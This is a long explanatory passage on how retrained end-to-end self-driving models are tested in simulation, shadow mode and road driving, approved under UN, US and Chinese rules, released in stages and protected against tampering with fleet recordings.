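Tests called simulation differ in how closed-loop they are, meaning how much the candidate model's driving affects what happens next. The first version of NAVSIM takes one plan from the model and simulates it for a few seconds while other road users follow their recorded paths, so *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) classes it as open-loop. In Bench2Drive, which runs in the CARLA simulator, other vehicles react to the model's driving.

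The simulator AlpaSim rebuilds recorded scenes in three dimensions and draws new camera images as the retrained model drives through them. According to *ARGUS*, the images are faithful only near the original path, so AlpaSim keeps the car within four metres on either side of it. That is about one lane's width, enough to steer round a tyre in the road but not to swerve across two lanes. The other road users still follow the recording, so if the car brakes for the tyre, a van behind may hit it where a real driver would have slowed down. Some simulators control the other vehicles with a formula for keeping a safe distance, which avoids this false collision but leaves out careless drivers.

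How closely simulation matches the road depends on what engineers measure. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, compared NVIDIA's internal simulator with real drives by the same model, 138 at junctions and 75 on bends. The correlation was above 0.9 for both the closest distance to another vehicle and the distance from the lane centre. They then used simulation to sharpen the estimate from the road. With n real drives that also have a simulated copy, and k further drives in simulation only, the variance of the estimated average shrinks to

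1 − (k / (k + n)) · ρ²

of its original value, where ρ is the correlation. For closest distance at junctions, with 781 extra simulated drives and a correlation of 0.995, the variance fell by 83%. Getting the same precision from the road alone would have taken 807 real drives.

The method gains little when the correlation is low. Luo and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.43 between open-loop tests and interactive simulation for how often a car came within one second of a collision at junctions. At that value, the formula gives a reduction of about 16% for the same numbers of drives. The good results also come from a favourable case, in which the same model made the recorded and simulated drives, so the two mostly stay close. A retrained model may leave the recorded path. The method also estimates averages, while the crashes that matter most are in the tail of the distribution.

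Huang and colleagues tested whether an improvement in simulation carried over to a real vehicle. They used two published versions of an end-to-end model, ReCogDrive, the second of which had extra training that raised its simulation score from 0.861 to 0.904. They ran both in an electric van, in six pairs of drives, and the safety driver did not know which version was driving. The improved version got further into a left-hand bend in every pair, reaching an average of 51.6 metres along the route compared with 41.2. But the safety driver had to stop all twelve drives before the end of the bend. The simulator had ranked the versions correctly, but its scores did not show that neither could complete the bend. Neither model had trained on data from the van, which probably explains part of the failure.

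The software can also change between the simulator and the car. One engineer told Song and colleagues that models can behave differently after being converted to run on the car's smaller computer. Developers therefore have to repeat some tests on the converted model, using the same hardware as the cars.

### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the candidate model runs in live traffic without putting anyone at risk, because the driver or the current model stays in control. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places this step after simulation and before a limited release.

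Shadow mode tests the model on current roads, on the car's real hardware and over far more driving than log replay does. It can reveal faults that appear only under live timing. In *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), a study of software updates for robots and similar agents, shadow mode found 40% of the detected regressions after the candidate had passed isolated tests. That share may differ for cars.

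Shadow mode has the same weakness as log replay. The car doesn't carry out the candidate's plan, so testers can't learn how other road users would have responded. But shadow mode is very good at counting false alarms. If the candidate would have braked for a patch of tar, and the car drove over it without harm, the braking would have been unnecessary.

Suppose the carmaker runs the candidate in shadow mode on 1% of the example fleet. Those 10,000 cars drive 400,000 km a day. If the candidate would brake needlessly once per 1,000 km, engineers would have 400 cases after the first day. The cars would encounter only about four tyres in the road each day, so engineers would need 25 days to collect a hundred cases. A large end-to-end model may leave no room on the car's computer for a second model, which would rule out shadow mode.

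### Supervised road driving

Driving with a trained supervisor is the only one of these tests in which real people react to what the candidate model does. Engineers record how often the supervisor takes over, along with harsh braking, traffic violations and near misses.

When a human takes over from the driving model, engineers can't observe whether the car would otherwise have crashed. Waymo simulates what would have happened without the takeover and adds any simulated collisions to the real ones (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025, *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*). It is again uncertain how other road users would have behaved, but only for the few seconds after the takeover.

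Takeover rates are hard to compare between companies because supervisors differ in caution and test routes differ in difficulty. The campaign group Consumer Watchdog criticised plans for a robotaxi service using Nuro's technology, partly because Nuro had driven fewer test miles in 2025 than in 2024 and its takeover rate had risen. These are fair reasons to ask questions, but moving to harder streets would also raise the rate.

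Test fleets are also small. A hundred cars each driving 300 km a day would cover 900,000 km in a month and come across about nine tyres.

### What mileage can prove

Mileage seems to offer a simpler answer, which is to drive the candidate until its record speaks for itself. Suppose the model causes fatal crashes at a constant rate of r per kilometre. The chance of seeing none in n kilometres is approximately

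e^(−r·n).

If fatal crashes occur at a rate of r per kilometre, the chance of driving n kilometres without one falls to 5% when r·n = 3.0. Engineers who record no fatal crash in n kilometres can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show with that confidence that the rate is below one per 100 million km, engineers need 300 million km without a fatal crash.

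| Fleet | Distance per day | Time for 300 million km |
|---|---|---|
| One million cars, 40 km a day each | 40 million km | 7.5 days |
| 3,000 robotaxis, 300 km a day each | 900,000 km | about 11 months |

One fatal crash during the test, even one due to bad luck, raises the required distance to about 474 million km, which would take the robotaxis 17 months. A good model can easily fail the test. If its true fatal crash rate is half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of completing 300 million km without a fatal crash. At a tenth of the limit, the chance is 74%.

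*Certified Control* (2021) gives the corresponding American figure. Human drivers have about one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so showing with 95% confidence that a driving system matches them takes about 275 million miles without one. Waymo's fleet would need about 46 weeks to drive that far at its November 2026 pace of 6 million miles a week. Tesla announced more than 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles without a "notable" safety incident, according to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about one notable incident per 127,000 miles. The distance is far too short to show whether the cars match human drivers on fatal crashes, which would take more than 700 times as many miles.

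Drivers supervise the model in the million-car fleet, so a week without a fatal crash would show only that the model is safe with an attentive driver. Those drivers may be preventing most of the crashes the model would have alone.

Frequent updates make the problem worse. If an operator with 3,000 robotaxis replaces the model every month, each version drives 27 million km. If a version has no fatal crashes in that distance, the operator can conclude only that its fatal crash rate is below one per 9 million km, which is eleven times the limit it needs to show. A version would have to stay in use for about eleven months to drive far enough.

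### Commoner events

Engineers therefore compare versions on less severe events, which happen often enough to count. For events that occur at random, the distance each version has to drive is approximately

6.2 · (r_old + r_new) / (r_new − r_old)²,

if engineers accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of catching a real increase. To detect a 20% rise, they need about 340 events from the old version and 410 from the new one, however rare the event is. The times below are for one version driving in the whole fleet.

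| How often the old version has the event | Distance per version | One million cars | 3,000 robotaxis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once per 1,000 km | 340,000 km | 12 minutes | 9 hours |
| Once per 100,000 km | 34 million km | 20 hours | 38 days |
| Once per million km | 340 million km | 8.5 days | 1 year |
| Once per 100 million km | 34 billion km | 2.3 years | 103 years |

A robotaxi operator could compare two versions of its driving model on harsh braking overnight and on minor collisions within a couple of months. Real comparisons take longer because both versions must be tested in similar weather and traffic, and 12 minutes of driving would cover only one time of day.

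Engineers have to use common events to learn about rare ones. Harsh braking may be a poor measure, because a model that overlooks pedestrians also brakes less often for them. Collisions are better, especially when engineers sort them by severity. Waymo predicts collision rates per million miles for each level of severity and compares them with rates for human drivers. It also reports injury crashes for the miles its cars have already driven. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) covers enough miles to compare injury crashes with those of human drivers, but too few to settle how deaths compare. Many software versions drove those miles, so the comparison combines their results.

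### Whether old evidence still counts

Developers and critics disagree about what a company may conclude from such a record once it has retrained the model.

*Certified Control* takes the strict view that any change to the code invalidates the statistical evidence from earlier miles, so the count starts again from zero. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts that evidence can sometimes pass from one version to the next, but considers this probably infeasible for machine learning because nobody can explain what the model has learned. Engineers can trace which functions depend on a few changed lines of ordinary software, but retraining can change every weight in the network. It can also cause negative flips, where the new model fails in scenes the old one handled, including scenes unrelated to the new clips.

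Waymo says that no single kind of evidence, including mileage, decides a release. Favarò and colleagues describe the twelve criteria behind its decisions. Some cover processes, such as cybersecurity and the handling of known risks, and others cover driving. One driving criterion compares the candidate in simulated emergencies with a model of a sober, attentive human driver. Others cover traffic rules, stops in bad places, encounters with pedestrians and cyclists, and situations that could cause severe injuries. Methodology owners report on each criterion, a steering committee makes a recommendation, and a safety board decides.

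The company combines test data on the candidate with driving data from earlier approved versions that "remain behaviorally relevant". It may rely more or less on the old data, depending on how much the software has changed. It also compares the candidate's predicted collisions with those of earlier releases and looks for an engineering reason for each difference. After approval, it releases the new version in stages and checks whether the cars perform as predicted.

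This last step supports the developers' best argument. Even if miles driven with the old network reveal little about the new one, they do test the method of prediction. A company whose forecasts have been right for many successive releases has some reason to trust its next one, but outsiders can't check those forecasts. Favarò and colleagues leave out Waymo's numerical targets and say that nobody can yet combine all the sources of risk into one figure. The testing experts whom Song and colleagues interviewed had no agreed threshold for "safe enough" either.

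Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University, who originated the safety standard UL 4600, worries about failures that nobody has seen yet. He doesn't object to using mileage as evidence, since the standard encourages companies to use evidence from operation. In 2018 he described a "heavy tail safety ceiling". Suppose a model fails once per million kilometres. If it has ten equally common kinds of failure, fixing one removes a tenth of the risk. If it has 100,000, fixing one removes almost none, so the regression set grows as failures are repaired while the car stays about as dangerous as before.

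Koopman (2024) examined one such rare failure in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*. In San Francisco in October 2023, another car threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about six metres. A good record on ordinary collisions would not have predicted this failure.

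He also rejects average risk as a sufficient test. With the law professor William Widen, he argues in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) that a driverless car must also meet legal and ethical constraints. A new version could reduce total injuries and still hit more cyclists. Waymo partly addresses this problem by examining cyclists and pedestrians separately and looking for severe scenes that its tests have missed. These criteria don't remove the heavy tail, and Waymo relies on monitoring after release to catch what its tests miss.

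Developers can object that resetting the count of test miles after every update would penalize repairs. A company that found a dangerous fault would have to choose between fixing it and keeping its evidence. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) similarly notes that a fatal crash during a study based only on mileage would call for a redesign, which could make the data obsolete.

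Conservative Bayesian inference is a way to calculate how much old evidence should count when engineers are fairly sure, but not certain, that the new version is no worse. Engineers state a few beliefs, and the calculation assumes the least favourable case that fits them. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives an example in which a car must fail in fewer than one in 1,000 scenes. The engineers are 80% confident beforehand that the failure rate is below one in 10,000, and 90% confident that the new conditions are no worse than the old. After 200 new scenes without a failure, they can be 84.4% confident that the car meets its target. Adding 1,000 old scenes without a failure raises this to 89.9%, about the same increase as 120 more failure-free new scenes would give.

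That example concerns the same software moving from winter to summer, and the researchers leave software updates to later work. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) models a change of version, and its result is less encouraging. If engineers are certain that the new version is no worse, all the old miles count. If they are only 80% confident, the new version may still need to drive almost as many miles as if the old one had never existed, even when the old one has driven 69 million miles without a death. A longer record can't rule out that the old version was very safe and the new one is worse, because the old record would be spotless in that case too.

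The dispute therefore depends largely on how confident engineers can be that retraining has done no harm, which they have to establish by testing the candidate itself rather than assume. In *ContinualDrive*'s main experiments, none of the 24 series of updates to two planners ended with a model that measurably beat the deployed one in interactive simulation. The predecessor's miles are much stronger evidence for a candidate that differs little from it and has passed a sealed test than for one that engineers trained from scratch and checked only against known failures.

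## Approving the update and fitting it to many kinds of car

A model that has passed its tests can still take months to reach cars. In many countries the carmaker may first need an authority's approval, and everywhere it has to adapt the model to run on each variant in its fleet.

### An audit of the update process

Type approval dates from a time when cars left the factory in their final form. An authority examines a sample car and approves the type, and the carmaker commits to making every car it builds match that type. An over-the-air update can make a car differ from the approved type years after it was sold.

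UN Regulation 156, in force since January 2021, deals with this problem. It belongs to a 1958 agreement whose members, including the EU countries, the United Kingdom and Japan, recognise one another's approvals. In the EU, it has applied since July 2022 to new vehicle types whose makers change approved properties by software after registration. Since July 2026 it has applied to every new complete vehicle from such makers, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a page from the Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval authority.

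Authorities audit the company before they approve any car under this regulation. They interview staff and examine the company's update-management system, meaning its written processes and the people responsible for them. A company that passes gets a certificate that lasts up to three years.

*UN Regulation No 156* (2021), published by the UN Economic Commission for Europe, also requires a record of each update. The record must state the update's purpose, the systems it may affect, which of those have type approval, and whether the company sought approval for the change. It must also confirm that the update passed its tests. But the regulation doesn't set the standard for passing, because the requirements for driving are in other regulations, so a company can keep good records and still release a model that drives badly.

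The carmaker has to tell owners what an update changes, which is easier for ordinary software than for a retrained network. Engineers can write that the car now recognises tyres lying flat in the lane, but they can't list negative flips they haven't found.

ISO 24089, an international standard for software update engineering, is the closest technical counterpart. It covers the company's organisation, its servers, the vehicle, the update package and the "campaign", the release of an update to a chosen group of cars. Carmakers don't have to follow it, but the UN's April 2026 draft guidance on Regulation 156 refers to it as support for showing compliance, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that collects working papers on vehicle rules.

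### The question that decides the delay

How long a model waits depends mostly on whether the update affects the approval. The carmaker assesses this itself, using the process that the authority audited. It has to consider whether:

- entries in the approval documents need to change
- the old test results no longer cover the updated car
- a changed function affects the approval.

If none of these applies, the carmaker records its reasoning and releases the model. Otherwise, the carmaker goes back to the authority, which either extends the existing approval or, for a larger change, requires a new one.

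Retraining a neural network makes it unclear whether its earlier test results still count. Suppose the approval rests partly on a track test in which the car stopped for a stationary vehicle, and the network has since been retrained on tyre clips, which may have changed every weight. On a strict reading, the test results belong to a network that the car no longer runs, so every retrained model would have to go back to the authority. On a lenient reading, the authority approved a behaviour, and the carmaker only has to repeat the track test with the new model. This is more workable, but repeating an old test finds only the faults that the test was designed to find. An update that adds a function, such as lane changes that the car starts by itself, affects the approval on either reading.

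Waiting also affects safety. The example fleet of one million cars encounters 400 tyres a day, so it would encounter about 33,600 during a 12-week wait for the improved model. A carmaker facing such a wait is also tempted to save up several months of changes for one application. Bhattacharjee and Shi (2025), in *Software Updates for Large-Scale Autonomous Vehicles Deployment*, argue for smaller releases, because engineers find it harder to tell which change caused a new fault when a release contains many.

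Each approval has a software identification number, which lets an inspector match a car's software to the approval. For driver assistance, the number is called R171SWIN, after UN Regulation 171. The carmaker must change it when an update leads to an extension of the approval or a new one. The number can stay the same after smaller updates, so two cars with the same number may run differently trained models. Engineers tracing a fault therefore also need the carmaker's own version records.

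According to a committee paper in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* (2026), a revised version of Regulation 156 requires a number for every approval that the carmaker assesses during an update to registered cars, unless the carmaker plans no updates for that system. Proposals from May 2026 would add matching provisions to 13 regulations. One retrained camera model could feed emergency braking, emergency lane keeping and driver assistance, each of which has its own approval. *UN R156* also records that in February 2026 OICA, the carmakers' international association, doubted that adding numbers to every regulation would achieve much.

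Updating cars already on the road raises a further legal problem, because type approval mainly governs cars before registration and national law applies afterwards. Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, asked countries to harmonise their laws so that registered cars could receive updates that affect the approval. The May 2026 proposals would let a carmaker apply for separate approvals for the software in new and registered cars. They would also make clear that an approval stays valid after production ends if the carmaker is still extending it for updates. Cars can need updates for 10 to 15 years, and a carmaker might otherwise have no valid approval to extend for a model it no longer builds.

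Governments also disagree about who should do the audit. In March 2026, after a case in which two authorities had split the work, Germany proposed that the authority approving a car should also have certified its maker's update system. The UK replied that this would have "huge consequences" for carmakers that use several authorities.

### UN rules for driver assistance and driverless cars

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), in force since September 2024, covers Level 2 systems. It combines an audit of the carmaker's documents with track tests, road tests and monitoring of cars in use.

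End-to-end models fit these rules badly. Gouweleeuw and Mostert (2026), writing in *ADAS L2 developments* from the position of RDW, the Dutch approval authority, explain that such models sometimes can't keep to specific limits in real traffic and that testers struggle to get the same result twice. The EU therefore uses an exemption for new technology, Article 39 of its type-approval regulation. The carmaker names the requirements its system can't meet and presents test results showing that the system is at least as safe as one that meets them. RDW then checks the carmaker's simulator, tests the car on a track and on public roads, and audits the company.

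This kind of approval at first covers only one member state. The authority and the carmaker also have to assess how each later software update affects the exemptions. A carmaker that chose an end-to-end model to save time on labelling may spend some of the time it saved on this extra assessment.

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for cars that drive without supervision, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two forms with the same technical requirements, according to *The UN GTR for ADS* by the security supplier AUTOCRYPT. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that recognise one another's type approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 can also serve countries where makers certify their own cars, but each country has to write it into national law.

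Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified the members on 30 July, which gave them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027. The EU already has its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles.

The new rules rely more on the company's safety management, safety case and monitoring after release than on tests with fixed pass marks, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. This approach suits a model that changes often, because the carmaker can revise the parts of the argument that the retraining affects. It also depends heavily on the authority's ability to judge the argument. Authorities lacked a frame of reference for auditing AI development,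 according to a proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *AI* to set up a UN group on AI in vehicles. The group has asked for time until June 2027 to deliver a reference document.

In October 2026, the Netherlands suggested that authorities audit how a carmaker manages AI, including its data, training, tests and handling of changes, much as they now audit its update process. According to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs, they would then not need to re-approve model updates. This would shorten the data loop more than any other proposal at the UN. But nobody outside the company would examine each model before release, so a weak audit could let many bad models through. Japan is concerned that engineers can't easily reproduce an end-to-end model's decisions or find the cause of an accident, and it wants the UN group to consider whether such systems need their own requirements.

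### Monitoring cars in use

Regulation 171 requires the carmaker to monitor its system after approval. It defines a "safety-critical occurrence" as a collision, with the system switched on, in which somebody needed medical help or a device such as an airbag deployed. Swerving round a tyre on the road doesn't count, although the carmaker's triggers would probably record it. A carmaker that looked only for safety-critical occurrences would therefore learn of the problem only after somebody had hit a tyre hard enough to cause one.

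Earlier warning signs would help authorities too. The European Commission presented research in October 2026 on several candidates, using recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from an American study of everyday driving. Distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an area under the curve of 0.883. This is the chance that the measure ranks a random crash as riskier than a random stretch of normal driving, so guessing would give 0.5. Time to collision scored 0.832. The measures can therefore recognise dangerous moments, but the experiment didn't test whether a software version with fewer such moments also has fewer crashes.

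### The United States: release first, recall if necessary

American carmakers certify their own cars against federal safety standards, and no federal standard covers the performance of a driving model as a whole, so a company can retrain its model and send it to customers without federal approval. Some states, including California, require permits for driverless cars.

In the United States, the regulator acts after software is released. If a company or the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) finds a safety defect, the company has to notify the agency and owners and repair the cars for free. An over-the-air update counts as a repair. In 2025 Waymo recalled more than 1,200 robotaxis because their software could misjudge stationary objects such as chains and gates, which had led to low-speed collisions. Waymo had replaced the software months before it filed the recall. Under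 type approval, it might have needed an authority's agreement before sending out the same repair.

The American system depends on someone noticing the defect and on the repair working. Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen Autopilot's checks on driver attention, and four months later NHTSA began investigating whether the update had been enough. The agency also requires companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving or Level 2 assistance. In 2026 it asked to reinstate this scheme for three years with lighter requirements. It is also revising its voluntary guidance on automated driving, but it is accepting comments on the topics until July 2027.

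The American rules allow the fastest data loop. No authority checks the model before release, so the public bears the risk of any fault that the company's own tests miss.

### China: file first, and fewer surprises

China requires approval before a car is sold and a filing for each over-the-air update. Filing is enough if the update leaves safety, energy use, emissions and theft protection unchanged. If it alters a car's main technical parameters, the company must first amend the product's approval. Updates to automated driving at Level 3 or above need the industry ministry's permission.

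In February 2025 the ministry and the market regulator tightened this system with a joint notice on approvals, recalls and online updates. A company may not release software that it hasn't filed, or use an update to hide a defect that calls for a recall. In April the ministry told carmakers to update less often and not to use customers as testers for unfinished driver assistance. This followed a fatal crash in March involving a Xiaomi car that had been driving with assistance shortly before the impact. A mandatory national standard for software updates has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026.

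These rules directly affect how often companies retrain their models. A company that used to improve its model every few weeks now has to file each version, and officials have asked it to release fewer. China is also writing a national regulation for automated driving that builds on the draft global rules with more detailed provisions.

### Learning inside the car

None of these regimes has a procedure for a car that changes its own driving model between updates. GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that carmakers' representatives at a UN meeting in September 2022 agreed that a new version of AI software needs approval before deployment if it is relevant to type approval. An expert from the International Telecommunication Union said that such software must be frozen and tested beforehand. If a car learned as it drove, its maker would have no fixed version to test,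 and a Chinese carmaker would have none to file.

American federal law doesn't forbid cars from retraining their own models. But if they did, each car would soon have a different model, and a company that discovered a defect would struggle to say which cars had it.

Federated learning avoids the problem as long as the cars don't drive on the weights they compute, because the averaged model then goes through the same tests and approvals as any other. Versions that keep the final layers private to each car are much harder to reconcile with these rules.

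### Eighteen versions of one model

The number of variants multiplies across hardware and regions. Suppose a carmaker has used three camera sets and three computers, and has built six of the nine possible combinations. It sells all six in Europe, North America and China, where signs, traffic rules and approvals differ. One improved model then becomes 18 packages, one for each combination in each region.

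Each package needs its own tests. If the regression set has 10,000 scenes of 20 seconds, playing it once in real time on the car's own computer takes about 56 hours. Testing all eighteen packages takes about 1,000 hours, which is six weeks on one test bench or about four days on ten. Some cars will have missed recent updates, so if a car can update from any of the last three versions, engineers have to check 54 installation routes. If the carmaker introduces a new camera on two of its computers, it adds six packages, an increase of a third.

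Cameras differ in ways that retraining can't remove. A forward camera with a 60-degree view and a picture 1,920 pixels wide shows a lorry tyre one metre across, lying flat 100 metres ahead, as about 17 pixels by 5. An older camera with the same view but a picture 1,280 pixels wide shows it as 11 by 3, and the tyre reaches 17 pixels only at 67 metres. At 130 km/h, the car with the older camera gets the same detail almost a second later. Engineers can shrink pictures from the new camera to resemble the old one's and train on both, but they can't add detail that the old camera never captured.

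At 36 frames a second, a car's computer has 28 milliseconds to process each set of camera pictures before the next arrives. The small detector in the AdaptAV experiments takes 5 milliseconds per picture on an automotive computer, so eight cameras need 40 milliseconds if the computer handles the pictures one after another, which limits it to 25 sets a second. A computer half as fast would manage about 12, and a car at 130 km/h would travel nearly three metres between sets. Processing several pictures together saves some time, but an end-to-end model is usually far larger than this detector.

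Engineers therefore compress the model. One common method is quantisation, which stores each weight as a whole number between −127 and 127:

q = round(w / s), where s = (largest absolute weight) / 127.

If the largest weight is 2.54, then s is 0.02. A weight of 0.137 becomes 7, which stands for 0.14, and a weight of 0.008 becomes 0. A model with 100 million weights shrinks from 400 MB to 100 MB and runs faster. Rounding also slightly moves the boundaries between the model's answers, so each compressed version can have negative flips of its own.

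Variants also affect the start of the loop. A trigger like Tesla's works with only one network, so if all 18 packages contain different networks and each uses 50 triggers, engineers have to train 900 small classifiers for every release. Otherwise they have to drop some triggers on the rarer cars, which then send fewer useful clips, and the next model suits those cars less well.

### Matching packages to cars

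Each car must also get the complete package meant for it. Bhattacharjee and Shi recommend shipping the weights together with the code that prepares the pictures, the code that interprets the output, and the calibration data. A new model combined with old picture-preparation code can run without an error message but detect very little. The new software must also work with the rest of the car. Liotou and colleagues report that advanced cars can have more than 100 control units, which makes updates and compatibility hard to manage. If a new planner sends messages in a format that the brakes don't recognise, the car won't brake properly even if both are working correctly. The safest approach is for a central program to install all the connected parts as one transaction and restore all the old versions if any part fails.

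Weiß, Navalgund and colleagues (2025), in *An OpenSource CI/CD Pipeline for Variant-Rich Software-Defined Vehicles*, built an update system that chooses packages from a table of compatible hardware and software. They tested it on two simulated vehicle variants with different control units, and on small wheeled robots that parked themselves in a laboratory. Every target got the right software, and both simulated variants returned correctly to their earlier versions on command. The experiment shows that this way of matching software to hardware can work. A carmaker's fleet is much harder to update correctly, since its table has thousands of entries and some are wrong because a workshop has replaced a part.

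Carmakers could reduce approval work by having a driving system approved once and using it in several car models. The UK put forward initial ideas for this under Regulation 185 in October 2026, citing lamps and tyres, which are already approved separately from the car. A supplier would avoid a full assessment for each vehicle type. But a driving system's safety depends on the car's brakes, camera positions and size, so each vehicle would still need some validation. The UK also foresees suppliers withholding information and disputes over legal responsibility.

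Older cars eventually can't run the new model. The carmaker can train a smaller student model for them, replace their computers, or leave them on an old model and only repair faults. Musk told investors in January 2025 that Tesla would have to replace the third-generation computers of customers who had bought Full Self-Driving. Training a smaller student is the cheapest choice, but it adds to the number of software packages, and the student may lack the capacity to handle rare situations.

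### Releasing in stages

Even an approved and well-matched package should not go to every car at once. The carmaker sends it to a small group, compares those cars with the ones still running the old model, and widens the release if nothing looks wrong. The table shows the expected results of one week at each stage in the example fleet, assuming each car drives 40 km a day. Where it gives two figures, the second is for a new model that causes twice as many events as the old one. The rates are the same illustrative ones as before.

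| Cars in the stage | Distance in a week | Harsh braking (1 per 1,000 km) | Minor collisions (1 per million km) | Fatal crashes (1 per 100 million km) | Tyres encountered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 280,000 km | 280 or 560 | 0.3 or 0.6 | 0.003 or 0.006 | 3 |
| 10,000 | 2.8 million km | 2,800 or 5,600 | 2.8 or 5.6 | 0.03 or 0.06 | 28 |
| 100,000 | 28 million km | 28,000 or 56,000 | 28 or 56 | 0.3 or 0.6 | 280 |
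| 1,000,000 | 280 million km | 280,000 or 560,000 | 280 or 560 | 2.8 or 5.6 | 2,800 |

Data from a thousand cars would reveal a doubling of harsh braking within a day. It is also good for detecting failed installations, restarts and overheating computers. It provides almost no information about collisions, and the cars encounter only three tyres a week, too few to confirm that the update has fixed the fault it targets.

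A week with the update on 10,000 cars is too little to show reliably whether it causes more minor collisions. Suppose the carmaker halts the release if it sees six or more that week. A model with twice the old collision rate would still pass about half the time, while a model no worse than the old one would be halted about once in 15 releases. Only the 100,000-car stage reliably distinguishes the two, and by then a tenth of the fleet has the worse model. Fatal crashes are too rare to compare until long after the release is complete.

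Variants weaken the first stage further. If the carmaker picks its 1,000 cars at random, a variant that makes up 1% of the fleet gets about ten of them. Together those ten drive 2,800 km in a week and brake hard about three times. Taking the same number of cars from each of the 18 packages still gives only about 56 per package. Volunteers also make a poor first group, because people who sign up for early software probably watch the road and the system more closely than other drivers do.

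Software can monitor dozens of measures at once and halt the release when one of them changes significantly, but each added measure makes a false alarm more likely. If it checks 20 independent measures and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, it will raise at least one in 64% of harmless releases. A stricter threshold for each measure reduces false alarms but takes longer to catch a real fault, so it makes sense to set a loose threshold for collisions and a strict one for comfort.

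### Halting and going back

Halting a release only stops more cars from getting the model. Cars that already have it need a rollback, which returns them to the previous version. Many vehicles have two areas of storage for this purpose. The car runs the software in one while it writes the update to the other and checks it, then switches over when parked. If the new version fails its checks or behaves oddly, the car switches back without another download. Sending a new 400 MB download to a million cars would cost $240,000 at $0.60 per gigabyte.

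Bhattacharjee and Shi suggest sending only the differences between versions, which works well for ordinary code. It helps less with a retrained network, since training changes most of the weights. Adapters leave the old network frozen, so their updates are much smaller.

Undoing an update is harder when something outside the model has also changed. Waymo's fix for how its cars handled chains and gates included new software and a new map, and the company installed both at its central garage to keep them matched to the sensors. A car that went back to the old software but kept the new map could perform worse than one with both old or both new.

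A rollback also restores the old model's faults. If the carmaker released the update to repair a dangerous defect, bringing the defect back is hardly acceptable, and in the United States it would undo the recall repair. The carmaker then has to restrict the system until a corrected model is ready, for instance by switching off assistance on certain roads or limiting the speed. A robotaxi operator can suspend its service instead, as Amazon's Zoox did in one city after an unoccupied vehicle collided with another car. Zoox resumed service after an over-the-air update. A carmaker can't do the same with cars that owners rely on every day, and owners who paid for driver assistance will notice when it is switched off.

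## Protecting the loop against tampering and theft

Staged releases and rollbacks protect drivers against the carmaker's mistakes. They work less well against sabotage, because a saboteur can plant a fault in the model that stays hidden until a particular object appears in the road. Other attackers steal the recordings.

*Safeguarding Connected Autonomous Vehicle Communication* (Aledhari, Razzak and colleagues, 2025) cites a report by the security company Upstream, which found that servers, keyless entry systems and mobile apps were among the most common ways into connected vehicles. At least 80% of the attacks were remote. A data loop adds servers for attackers to target, regular file transfers in both directions, and outside staff with access to the recordings.

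### Staged scenes and compromised cars

Anybody can get a scene into the loop by leaving an odd object where cars will film it. People have already interfered with robotaxis in the street, as in 2023, when activists in San Francisco immobilised some by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. But a staged clip is still a genuine recording, so if somebody leaves a tyre in the road, the labeller marks a tyre and the model learns something correct. The attacker mainly skews the mix of scenes in the dataset and adds to upload costs.

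The location rule in Karpathy's patent could make this worse, because it lets the server request pictures from every passing car. If 500 fleet cars pass in a day, one staged tyre produces 500 clips, more than the 400 that the example fleet of one million cars collects from all genuine encounters. A carmaker can cap the clips it accepts from one place, which also keeps the dataset varied.

A car under the attacker's control is more dangerous because it can send scenes that never happened. Its owner may keep it in a garage for years and can open up its computer. The usual protection is to sign each recording. A security chip in the car holds a private key that never leaves the chip. The car's software calculates a checksum of the finished clip, and the chip signs the checksum with the key. The server can then use the matching public key to check that this car produced the clip and that nobody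 has altered it since. A typical signature adds 64 bytes to a ten-second clip from eight cameras, which takes up 80 MB when compressed. If the signed data include the time and a serial number, an attacker can't send an old clip again as a new one.

A signature proves where a clip came from, not that the scene was real. If an attacker holds a screen in front of the camera, or takes over the computer that passes the pictures to the chip, the chip still signs the false clip. A camera that signs its own pictures protects against false pictures from the computer, but not against the screen. The car's computer also has to compress the video, which invalidates the camera's signature. Blurring faces on the server also invalidates the clip's signature, so the server has to sign the blurred copy and record which original it replaced.

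Other sensors and other cars can expose some false scenes. Lidar can show that a tyre is only an image on a screen, because its shape is wrong. If one car reports a tyre in the middle lane and the next 20 cars drive through the same spot without slowing, the report is probably false or the tyre has gone. These checks work best for stationary objects on busy roads. They can't confirm that a deer ran across the road, or verify anything on a lane that only one fleet car uses all day. They also don't detect staged scenes, because every car that hasn't been tampered with records the same object.

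### What a small share of poisoned data can do

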